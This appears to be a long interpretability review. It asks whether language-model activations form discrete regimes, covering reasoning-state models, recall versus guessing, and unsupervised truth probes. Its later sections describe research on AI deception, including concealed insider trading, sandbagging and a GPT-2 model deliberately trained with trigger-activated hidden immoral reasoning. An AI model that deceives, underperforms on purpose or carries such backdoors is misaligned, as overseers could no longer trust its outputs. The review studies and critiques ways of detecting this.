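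It is also unclear whether the gains are out of sample, because the paper describes no split into fitting and test traces for these figures. After shuffling, the gains became negative, ranging from −0.05 to −0.44. Several rules should rarely do worse than one on the data used to fit them, provided that each is applied to the steps it was fitted to, so the negative values could mean that the test used new data. They could also arise if the current sentence's state determines the rule for the next step, since shuffling makes that state a poor predictor of which rule fits.

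The test closest to an out-of-sample one was transfer between benchmarks. The researchers trained the encoder on GSM8K, froze it, and applied switching models fitted on one benchmark to traces from another. Among GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, the transferred models still beat a linear baseline for the new benchmark. This is the paper's best evidence that the switching rules generalize, though decoding the states still used each whole trace.

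The researchers also report that the transition tables from these three benchmarks had a similarity of at least 0.85. That is less impressive, because tables with persistent states are similar whatever order the states follow. With four states and persistence of 0.8, a model that moves through its states in a fixed cycle scores 0.88 against one that switches between them at random. The table from MATH-500 matched the others less well.

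### Whether the states match stages of reasoning

To find out what the states meant, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label each GSM8K sentence with a stage such as planning, calculating or checking. In Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed or handled uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Sentences giving the final answer were also concentrated in one state in each of the three models examined. Sentences that planned or set up the problem were spread more widely across states.

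Independent labels improve on naming clusters by eye, but they don't rule out surface explanations. Final answers come at the end and use stock phrases, and a sentence that checks earlier work often begins with "Wait". A classifier given only a sentence's first word and position might predict the states just as well.

Gupta and Kumar studied the same Llama reasoning model at a different middle layer and on harder problems, and their states did not match labelled phases. Activations did shift at the boundaries between phases, but only by about 0.29 standard deviations along one principal component. CEBRA may recover a signal that their method missed, or its emphasis on neighbouring sentences may make position and subject look like stages. Running both methods on the same traces would help settle this.

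### Swapping, steering and pruning

The paper presents three further results as showing that the states matter to the model. They support quite different claims.

For the state-swap test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but shuffled which rule went with which state. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. This tests only the fitted description, because the language model itself was never run with any changes. A smooth process would give the same result. Suppose each value is the square of the one before, and an analyst approximates the squaring curve with two straight lines, the first touching it at 0.5 and the second at −0.5. At 0.5, the first line correctly predicts 0.25, but the second predicts −0.75. Swapping the lines therefore makes the prediction much worse, even though the process follows a single rule.

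Applying one model's rules to the other model's traces has the same limitation. On average, base-model rules lost 25.1% of the achievable R² on reasoning traces, and reasoning-model rules lost 17.4% on base traces. The researchers infer from this difference that reasoning training builds on dynamics already present in the base model. But the absolute losses were almost equal, at 0.097 and 0.096. The percentages differ because the achievable R² was lower for reasoning traces.

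The transplant experiment does intervene on a language model. The researchers took problems that a base model had failed in eight out of eight attempts, then steered that model while it tried each problem eight more times. The steering acted on the final layer, once every 20 tokens:

1. Encode the base model's activation with the reasoning model's encoder and find the nearest state.

2. Look up the most likely next state in the reasoning model's transition table.

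3. Calculate how the predicted next position would change if that state were nearly certain.

4. Convert the change back into an activation, rescale it, and add it to the residual stream.

| Model | Benchmark | Problems | Solved at least once with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen 1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
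| Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

The paper compares these figures with a base-model score of zero, but that score is zero because the researchers selected problems the base model had failed eight times. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, and then has a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection, an unsteered model would solve 8/17, or 47%, of the selected problems on a fresh set of eight attempts. That estimate is probably too high for hard problems, but only one of the six results exceeds it. Running the base model again without steering would take little compute and provide the missing control.

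The experiment also lacks a control that pushes activations in a random direction. This control matters because, with persistence at about 0.8, the most likely next state is usually the current one. The steering therefore mostly pushed the model toward its current state, which hardly amounts to transplanting one model's transitions into another. The push also had a fixed length of 8 for any activation of length 10 or more, however small the predicted change. Mack and Turner raised a small model's accuracy with a single vector and no switching model, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the switching model chose the right push.

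Base and reasoning models can also respond differently to the same change in their activations. The post *reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations* describes a direction, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the reasoning model backtrack but doesn't have this effect on the base model. Finding an activation pattern in both models therefore doesn't show that it has the same function in both.

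The pruning experiment tests whether the states are useful. For each state, the researchers used correct and incorrect solutions to estimate whether time spent in it was associated with failure. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four solutions and stops each at a quarter of the token budget. It then finishes only the one with the best score, which is based partly on these estimates. Finally, it generates some new solutions and picks an answer using another fixed score.

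PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among complete solutions, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, and the largest was 12.5 points, for Qwen-14B on SVAMP. The one loss was 2.1 points, for the same model on MMLU-Pro. Each set had only 18 to 50 problems, so one extra success on the 21 SVAMP problems raises the score by almost five points.

PrefixGuard uses correctness labels, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of problems for estimating which states are associated with failure. Self-consistency uses no labels, so a fairer baseline would also learn from labelled successes and failures. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) lists several such methods, including probes for the correctness of intermediate answers and CLUE, which clusters changes in activations from past successes and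 failures. Beating a plain probe trained on the same labels would be evidence that the switching states add something, but not that they are separate regimes, since slices of a continuum could be just as useful for pruning.

Harrasse and colleagues limit their claims to mathematical, symbolic and multi-step reasoning that a model writes out, and make none about retrieval, tool use, long-term planning or reasoning without visible steps. Their claims therefore don't cover a model recalling or guessing a novelist's birthplace, which may take a single token.

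## Recalling a fact versus guessing it

Researchers have studied recall and guessing by comparing the computation behind thousands of short completions. Most sorted the completions into known and unknown, or right and wrong, before looking inside the model. These sorting rules limit what we can conclude about regimes from the results.

### Four ways to complete a fact

In 2024, Saynova and colleagues objected that interpretability research had treated every correct completion as recall. They examined 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL completions used in earlier work and judged that 510 probably came from shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, builds a test set for each of four scenarios. It builds new sets for each model because different models store different facts.

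| Scenario | Subject | Condition on the prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Opening of a Wikipedia sentence | The original next word is not a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure | Among the top three for only one paraphrase of the query | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (in fact Berlin) |
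| Shallow heuristics | Invented name | Among the top three for at least five paraphrases, with one detectable shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact recall | Real and better known | Correct, among the top three for at least five paraphrases, no detectable shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The researchers then used causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

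1. Run the prompt normally and store every internal state.

2. Run it again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the original prediction.

3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one stored state, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For exact recall, restoring states from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had the largest effect. Earlier researchers had proposed that models look up facts there. For guesses and generic text, restoring states from late layers at the last token of the prompt had the largest effect. For heuristics, no single location was decisive. The two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

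In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject cut the prediction's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. An equal mixture of recall, heuristics and guesses gave about the same tracing result as recall alone, so averaging over unsorted completions can hide the guesses.

A small neural network trained on the tracing results identified the scenario 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But it learned from labelled examples, and its inputs were the measured effects of interventions, not the activations themselves, so its success doesn't show that activations fall into four groups.

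The test sets also differ in ways other than how the model computes its answers. The recall set contains only correct answers about better-known subjects, while the guesses concern obscure ones. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is also imperfect. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so even their example of recall could be a guess from the name. A prediction that recurs in two, three or four paraphrases is not in any set. Excluding these intermediate cases would produce two distinct groups even if predictions varied continuously between them.

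### Recalled errors

Later work separated recall from correctness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual queries and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the query. To measure this, they blocked attention to the subject and recorded how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Their example of an associated error is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which the model has learned to link strongly with Obama.

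In a late layer of Llama, associated errors overlapped with correct answers, while unassociated errors bunched together. A probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) A cluster of recalled answers, if one exists, would therefore include false answers that the model produced in much the same way as its true ones.

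The unassociated errors are the closest thing in this literature to a natural cluster of guesses, but Cheang and colleagues' explanation for them fits a continuum at least as well. When little information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, the activations there mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share, and the amount of information can presumably take any value. The categories come from splitting a continuous measure at the average for correct answers, so any correct answer with a below-average shift would have counted as unassociated had it been wrong.

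### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

Before a model guesses, its activations might already contain a signal that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers can train one without labels, but they need labels to find the directions that carry this signal.

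The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, called it unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each direction j by

$$s_j=\text{share of unknown names with } j \text{ active}-\text{share of known names with } j \text{ active}$$

They found each direction's lowest score across the four types of name and kept the direction whose lowest score was highest. They chose a direction for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

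Adding a large amount of the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all test questions about unknown names, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to give a made-up birth date for a player who does not exist. The unknown-name direction also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt.

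These additions were about twice as long as the activations themselves, far beyond anything the model produces on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong steering, but found that values within the natural range barely changed the refusal rate. They then copied the direction's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and computed

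$$\rho=\frac{\text{rise in refusals after copying the value}}{\text{natural difference in refusals between unknown and known names}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the direction carries the whole difference, but both published directions carried only a small fraction of it. The researchers also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value of this direction had a strong effect but removing the direction had a weak one, which could happen if other parts of the model hold the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had a stronger effect than copying in the value. A direction can therefore identify unfamiliar names, and force refusals when pushed hard, even if the model mainly relies on something else.

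### Mechanisms found by tracing single prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable network, mapped which features influenced which, and tested the maps by changing features in the original model.

The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When someone asked which sport he plays, features for "can't answer" were active and the model apologised. These features seem to be on by default in any chat. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed them. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random.

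The same circuit helps explain a false citation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model refuse to answer. The model can therefore recognise a name without recalling the requested fact about that person.

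The researchers found a similar contrast in arithmetic. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its features showed it taking the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of 23423, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the map showed no sign of a calculation. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to find a value that would produce that answer.

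These are good examples of different mechanisms producing similar-looking text. The researchers found them by inspecting chosen prompts, without clustering, so the examples don't show how common each mechanism is or whether intermediate cases exist. The maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and could have missed a calculation in the cosine example. Changing the model's answers about names often required much stronger feature activity than occurs naturally.

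### Whether recognition is a switch

The autoencoder directions look like switches partly because of how the autoencoder works. Ferrando and colleagues used a type that sets a direction's strength u to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold θ:

$$a=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Even if u rises smoothly from unfamiliar to familiar names, a jumps at θ. Ferrando and colleagues chose directions using scores that count only whether a is above zero, so the scores ignore any remaining variation in a.

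*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) included names of intermediate popularity. Its dataset has 1,200 real Polish people and places, in ten equal bands of Wikipedia popularity, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish the most popular names from the invented ones, then applied it to all the bands. In Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, the probe's score rose with popularity (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, although their probes still separated real names from invented ones.

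The probes may partly have learned what invented names look like, so the flat scores in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 don't necessarily show a switch between real and invented names. Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), measured how widely activity spread within a layer. This measure separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, whereas a measure of familiarity alone should have scored near 0.5.

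The rising scores in Bielik don't establish a continuous scale either, because an average can rise smoothly even when individual scores fall into two modes. Suppose every recognised name scores 0.9 and every unrecognised one 0.1, and the share of recognised names grows steadily from 10% in the least popular band to 90% in the most popular. The average then climbs from 0.18 to 0.82, but no name scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at how individual scores are spread within each band.

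Brzezinka's steering experiment has the same ambiguity. Pushing Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction steadily raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered them from 73% to zero for unknown ones. But the model always output its most likely next token, so at each steering strength a given question was either always refused or never refused. The steady change in refusal rates shows only that different questions flip at different strengths.

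### Groups built from labelled answers

CLUE, despite the word "clustering" in its full title, does not search for groups. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, designed it to judge whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. It takes the activations at every layer at the start and end of the written reasoning, and subtracts one from the other:

$$\Delta h=h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}$$

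Labels enter at the next step. An automatic checker marked thousands of mathematics solutions right or wrong, and the researchers averaged Δh over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. A new solution gets the label of the nearer average V, where distance is averaged over the L layers:

$$d(\Delta h,V)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert\Delta h_l-V_l\rVert$$

CLUE is a simple probe, and Liang and colleagues describe it as supervised. It worked well for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where it correctly classified 80.9% of the model's solutions as right or wrong. Calling every solution wrong would have scored about 55%. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, CLUE scored 81.1%, but calling every solution right would have scored 79%.

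CLUE's results are weaker outside mathematics. For questions about subjects such as law and physics, it scored 60.4% on the smaller model's solutions. Those solutions split 1,263 to 2,737 between the two labels, so always giving the more common label would have scored 68%.

Even high accuracy would not imply two clusters. Suppose a number x follows a bell curve centered at zero, and a solution is correct whenever x plus independent noise from the same distribution is above zero. Correct solutions then have a higher average x than incorrect ones, and assigning each solution to the nearer average gives the right label 75% of the time, even though the distribution of x has only one peak. The labels also record correctness rather than recall, so a lucky guess counts as a success and a recalled error as a failure. The two averages may also differ partly because correct and incorrect solutions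 differ in length.

### Attempts without labels

No published study appears to have separated recall from guessing by clustering activations without labels. The closest is *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), which ran k-means on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B at the last token of 61 prompts. The prompts asked for facts or sums, contained false premises, or mentioned things that do not exist. Akarlar named the five clusters retrieval, computation, reasoning, saddle and narrative. Their average rates of hallucination, meaning fluent false statements, ranged from 7% to 83%.

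The clusters largely follow the types of prompt. All four sums fell in one cluster, and 13 of the 14 false premises fell in another. A probe on the same activations failed to predict which of the prompts about invented things, or which of the false premises, led to more hallucination. Its predictions for the 14 factual prompts correlated at 0.45 with the actual rates, which could be chance in so small a group. Akarlar also chose K = 5 because it best matched the hallucination rates, so the clustering depended partly on labels. The silhouette score was 0.26 at K = 5 and higher at K = 6. Akarlar describes the clusters as soft and does not claim fully discrete states.

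The name "retrieval" seems especially doubtful. That cluster's size and hallucination rate match those of the six prompts that asked for US presidents by number. In 120 completions of those prompts, the model gave a correct answer twice and a listed wrong answer nine times. The other 109 completions counted as neither, so the hallucination rate stayed low even though the model rarely answered correctly.

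Two other studies come no closer to separating recall from guessing without supervision. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) also used hallucination labels to choose K, and reports no obvious pattern in its clusters. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that k-means matched labels for true and hallucinated statements with an accuracy of 0.892, and calls this unsupervised. But the measures it clusters describe how closely each layer aligns with factual meaning, so they seem to depend already on a standard of what is factual. It also targets truth rather than recall.

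### Two modes or one scale

The best evidence that recall and guessing are separate modes is that causal tracing points to different parts of the model for each. A continuous scale between the two could produce the same result. Every completion might combine information about the subject, retrieved in the middle layers, with a default answer that late layers derive from the rest of the prompt. As the subject information contributes less, the default answer matters more, so tracing at the two extremes would point to different parts of the model even though the model never switches modes.

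A single scale currently explains more of the evidence than separate modes do. Blocking the subject had an intermediate effect on guesses, Karpathy's name only weakly activated the "known answer" features, and some models' familiarity scores rise with popularity. The decision to refuse may well be abrupt, but that could come from applying a threshold to a graded signal. Separate modes are still possible, because no study has reported whether few activations fall between those for familiar names and those for unfamiliar ones.

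A direct test would vary familiarity smoothly and look for that gap. Let s be a name's position along a direction from unfamiliar to familiar, and let f be how often the model met the name in training. If there are two modes, f changes only the share π of names in the recall mode:

$$p(s\mid f)=\pi(f)\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_1,\sigma^2)+(1-\pi(f))\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_0,\sigma^2)$$

At middling familiarity the scores would form two humps with few names between them, provided that the modes are more than 2σ apart. Their variance would also peak there, because

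$$\text{var}(s\mid f)=\sigma^2+\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

If the two modes are 4σ apart, the variance is 5σ² when half the names are recognised, and falls towards σ² when nearly all or nearly none of them are. If familiarity is instead a single scale, the distribution should have one peak that moves gradually from left to right.

Wikipedia popularity is too rough a measure of f for this test, because two equally popular people may have appeared very different numbers of times in the training data. If recognition rises steeply but smoothly with exposure, the model could recognize one such person much more strongly than the other, which could create two humps without two modes. A researcher could avoid this by training a small model on text about invented people, randomly assigning each to appear once, twice, four times and so on up to 1,024 times. Random assignment would also prevent the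 form of a name from predicting its familiarity.

All the test prompts should use the same wording, with names of the same length. The researcher would choose the direction using only some of the rarest and most common names, then plot s for names in the middle. The plot should show s rather than a probe's estimated probability, because converting scores to probabilities can push them towards 0 and 1.

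A gap along one direction could still be a single feature with a threshold. If recall is a regime, other measurements should change with it. Among people mentioned equally often, those on the recall side of the gap should score higher on measurements such as attention to the name and the effect of restoring the middle layers. The researcher could also save copies of the model throughout training and track the model's activation for one person as mentions accumulate, to see whether it climbs gradually or jumps.

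## Truth, deception and the most prominent feature

Researchers who study recall and guessing can check a model's answers against an encyclopedia, but they can't check whether the model believes its answers, because nobody can observe the belief. A 2022 method seemed to avoid this problem by using activations alone to separate true statements from false ones. Later work showed that the method picks out the most prominent feature, as k-means does, and that this feature is often not truth. Detecting deception raises the same problem, and deception may also be rare.

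### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a point of logic. A clear statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. They expected few other features in a model to behave this way, so a direction that did might reveal what the model knows, even when its output is false and no human knows the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

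1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each version.

3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word itself.

4. Find a direction θ and an offset b that turn each normalised activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the statement is true, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

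The search minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L=\left[p(x^+)-\left(1-p(x^-)\right)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

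Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of the models' own answers. In the most promising test, they started the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was still 83.8% accurate, so the activations still held right answers that the model did not output.

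CCS divides the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher, which takes a little information from the labels.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition is not specific to truth. Sort the questions into two piles by any rule at all, such as whether they have an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for one pile and 0 for the other, and define a probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. Its loss is

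$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. This probe has a perfect score but identifies only the piles. The proof doesn't show that a single direction in activation space could compute the rule, or that the search would find that direction, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and paired the claim that a review was positive with the claim that it was negative. CCS, k-means with two clusters, and a split along the first principal component all recovered the sentiment well. When "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. K-means and the principal component now sorted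 the reviews mainly by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS runs, some of them perfectly, although the runs differed only in their random starting values.

The added word can satisfy a condition about opposites even though both members of a pair contain it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to an interaction between the word and the label. Suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" shifts activations along some direction by 6 in Banana prompts but by 2 in Shed prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average shift of 4, leaving +2 for Banana and −2 for Shed. The two members of each pair now have opposite values along this direction, as they would along a truth direction. If truth contributes +1 or −1 along another direction, splitting by the added word explains four fifths of their combined variance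 and splitting by truth explains one fifth.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, they told the model that Alice always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism, but left her answer out of the prompt. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted the answer Alice would have given about companies, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate.

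The experiments do not show that the model represents Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe in the first Alice experiment may only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The effect also varies between models. Laurito and colleagues found that only a few CCS runs on Mistral 7B produced probes that tracked Alice's stated opinion, and they could not reproduce the companies result in three models.

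Even so, the results count against any attempt to find truth or deception by clustering activations. K-means has no criterion for truth, and although CCS has one meant to favour it, its predictions largely agreed with those of the first principal component, which ignores that criterion. In ordinary conversations, the topic, the language or an opinion the user has stated could have the same effect as "Banana". Raising K to 4 might separate both Banana from Shed and true from false, but the analyst could not tell from the activations alone which division was truth.

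### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues use clustering to remove distractions rather than to find regimes. They average the two activations in each pair and cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, which does not need K to be set in advance. Within each cluster, they normalise the positive and negative versions separately. In the example above, this subtracts 6 from the Banana prompts and 2 from the Shed prompts, leaving only the difference due to truth.

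The table shows accuracy for Mistral 7B on film reviews with a distraction added. "First component" is the split along the first principal component.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS, normalised by cluster | First component | First component, normalised by cluster | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

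The improvement on random words is large. The test was fair because it used ordinary normalisation on the test data, so the probe had to work without the clusters. The method did little to improve the first component when the distraction was Alice's opinion.

Normalising within clusters assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which member is true. This is doubtful for film reviews, because an enthusiastic review reads as enthusiastic whichever label follows it. If HDBSCAN separated enthusiastic reviews from hostile ones, the same label would be true throughout each cluster, and normalising would subtract the difference the probe needs. The accuracies suggest that this mostly didn't happen, but it could explain part of the gap between these methods and the labelled probe.

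Cluster normalisation doesn't solve the problem of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether various claims were true, some of them common misconceptions. With or without cluster normalisation, the first component was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. A probe trained on labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the unsupervised method missed some of the available information.

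The method also cannot distinguish a model's beliefs from those of a character it simulates. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat also denies that it is round, so the simulated character's beliefs are as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that add more consistency conditions to fail for the same reason, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing.

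### What counts as deception

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. That rules out honest mistakes. A model playing a liar in a story may not intend to fool the reader, and a model that lies on instruction may only be doing what the user asked. They also exclude reflexes, such as a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users with a particular name. By contrast, a poker player's bluff depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

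These cases are hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an honesty-test scenario in which a guard conceals a security breach from the President. The model's reply included stage directions about the guard's posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

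A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, so the false claim may have been sincere.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, propose using consistency to tell guesses, mistakes and deception apart. A model that gives varying answers when asked which company developed the first commercial microprocessor is probably guessing. If it always answers AMD, it is mistaken. If it answers Intel when asked plainly but AMD when the user says they are loyal to AMD, they would call it deceptive.

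Their main test uses logic puzzles about who can contact whom. One score measures how often the model fails a long puzzle but correctly answers a shorter question within it. The other measures whether its errors lean towards one answer. Both scores rose with difficulty in most of the 16 models tested, and the researchers take high values on both as evidence of deception. But a model would also score highly on both if it checked short chains of contacts properly and assumed that long ones were unbroken. That would be a poor shortcut but not necessarily deception, because the model might believe its answers.

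### Probes trained on labelled lies

A probe trained on labelled examples can detect several kinds of deception. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes where a model deceived without such an instruction, for example by concealing insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other. It found that a direction that identifies lies can't necessarily be used to make a model lie or stop lying.

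*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studied what carries over between four deception datasets, which cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It averaged the activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B over each response and kept the 100 main directions of variation from one dataset. Those directions held enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses in every other dataset, so reducing the number of dimensions before clustering needn't destroy that information. But the probes used to show this needed labels from the new dataset to weight the 100 directions.

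*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that a set of specialised probes detected deception much better than a single probe. The best general-purpose probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, while using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, because those probes were chosen after the results were known. The wording of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the layer or the training data did.

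Deception may not be one regime, because its types differ. Smith and colleagues note that a chess program can often make a particular kind of attack without any internal feature for it, because it searches for each move separately. A model's lies might likewise have no shared mechanism. Then there would be no single cluster of lies to find, though a set of labelled probes could still detect the common kinds.

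### Misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts

Some experimental models reason by feeding an activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word, so their reasoning leaves no text to inspect. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a model of this kind, based on the small GPT-2, to have hidden misaligned reasoning. One trigger in the prompt, T, marked immoral reasoning that still ended in a moral answer. A second trigger, O, had no effect alone but led to immoral answers when T was also present.

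The training worked. The model's answers were moral 91.7% of the time with T alone, close to the 94.2% without triggers, and immoral 87.6% of the time with both triggers. Ramjee then trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O, and tested whether they could also distinguish prompts with only T from prompts with neither trigger. The model's answers to both groups of test prompts were nearly always moral. The probes were right 89.4% of the time on the model's first continuous thought, but only 58.3% on the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it.

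A simpler explanation is that the probe detected only traces of T in the activations. T was present in one group and absent from the other in both training and testing, so such a probe would have passed the test. Those traces might also fade over six thoughts. A third trigger that the model had learned to ignore would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probe also responded to that trigger, it would be detecting triggers rather than misaligned reasoning.

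### What labels supply

Unlike k-means, a labelled probe looks for the direction that best separates the two groups, even if that direction explains little of the total variance. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe isolating a particular concept as the main difficulty for unsupervised methods in *Aggregate and conquer*. Their detectors combine evidence from several layers and can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts. On one test of hallucination, the best detector was right 93.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, judging the same text, was right 65.2%.

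An analyst also needs labels to check whether a suspicious cluster contains lies. No published study appears to have found a cluster of deceptive answers in activations without labels. In the closest result, Wu and colleagues found that inconsistent answers gathered in one cluster of embeddings as puzzles got harder, though not in Llama. They identified the cluster by labelling each answer's behaviour. The cluster might also contain the hardest puzzles, or answers that rely on the shortcut described above.

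Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, needs no honesty labels but does not cluster. The method takes two runs of a model on the same question, one honest and one deceptive, and picks the one whose activations are harder to summarise. For each layer, it arranges the activations as a table and computes

$$\text{residual rank}=1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

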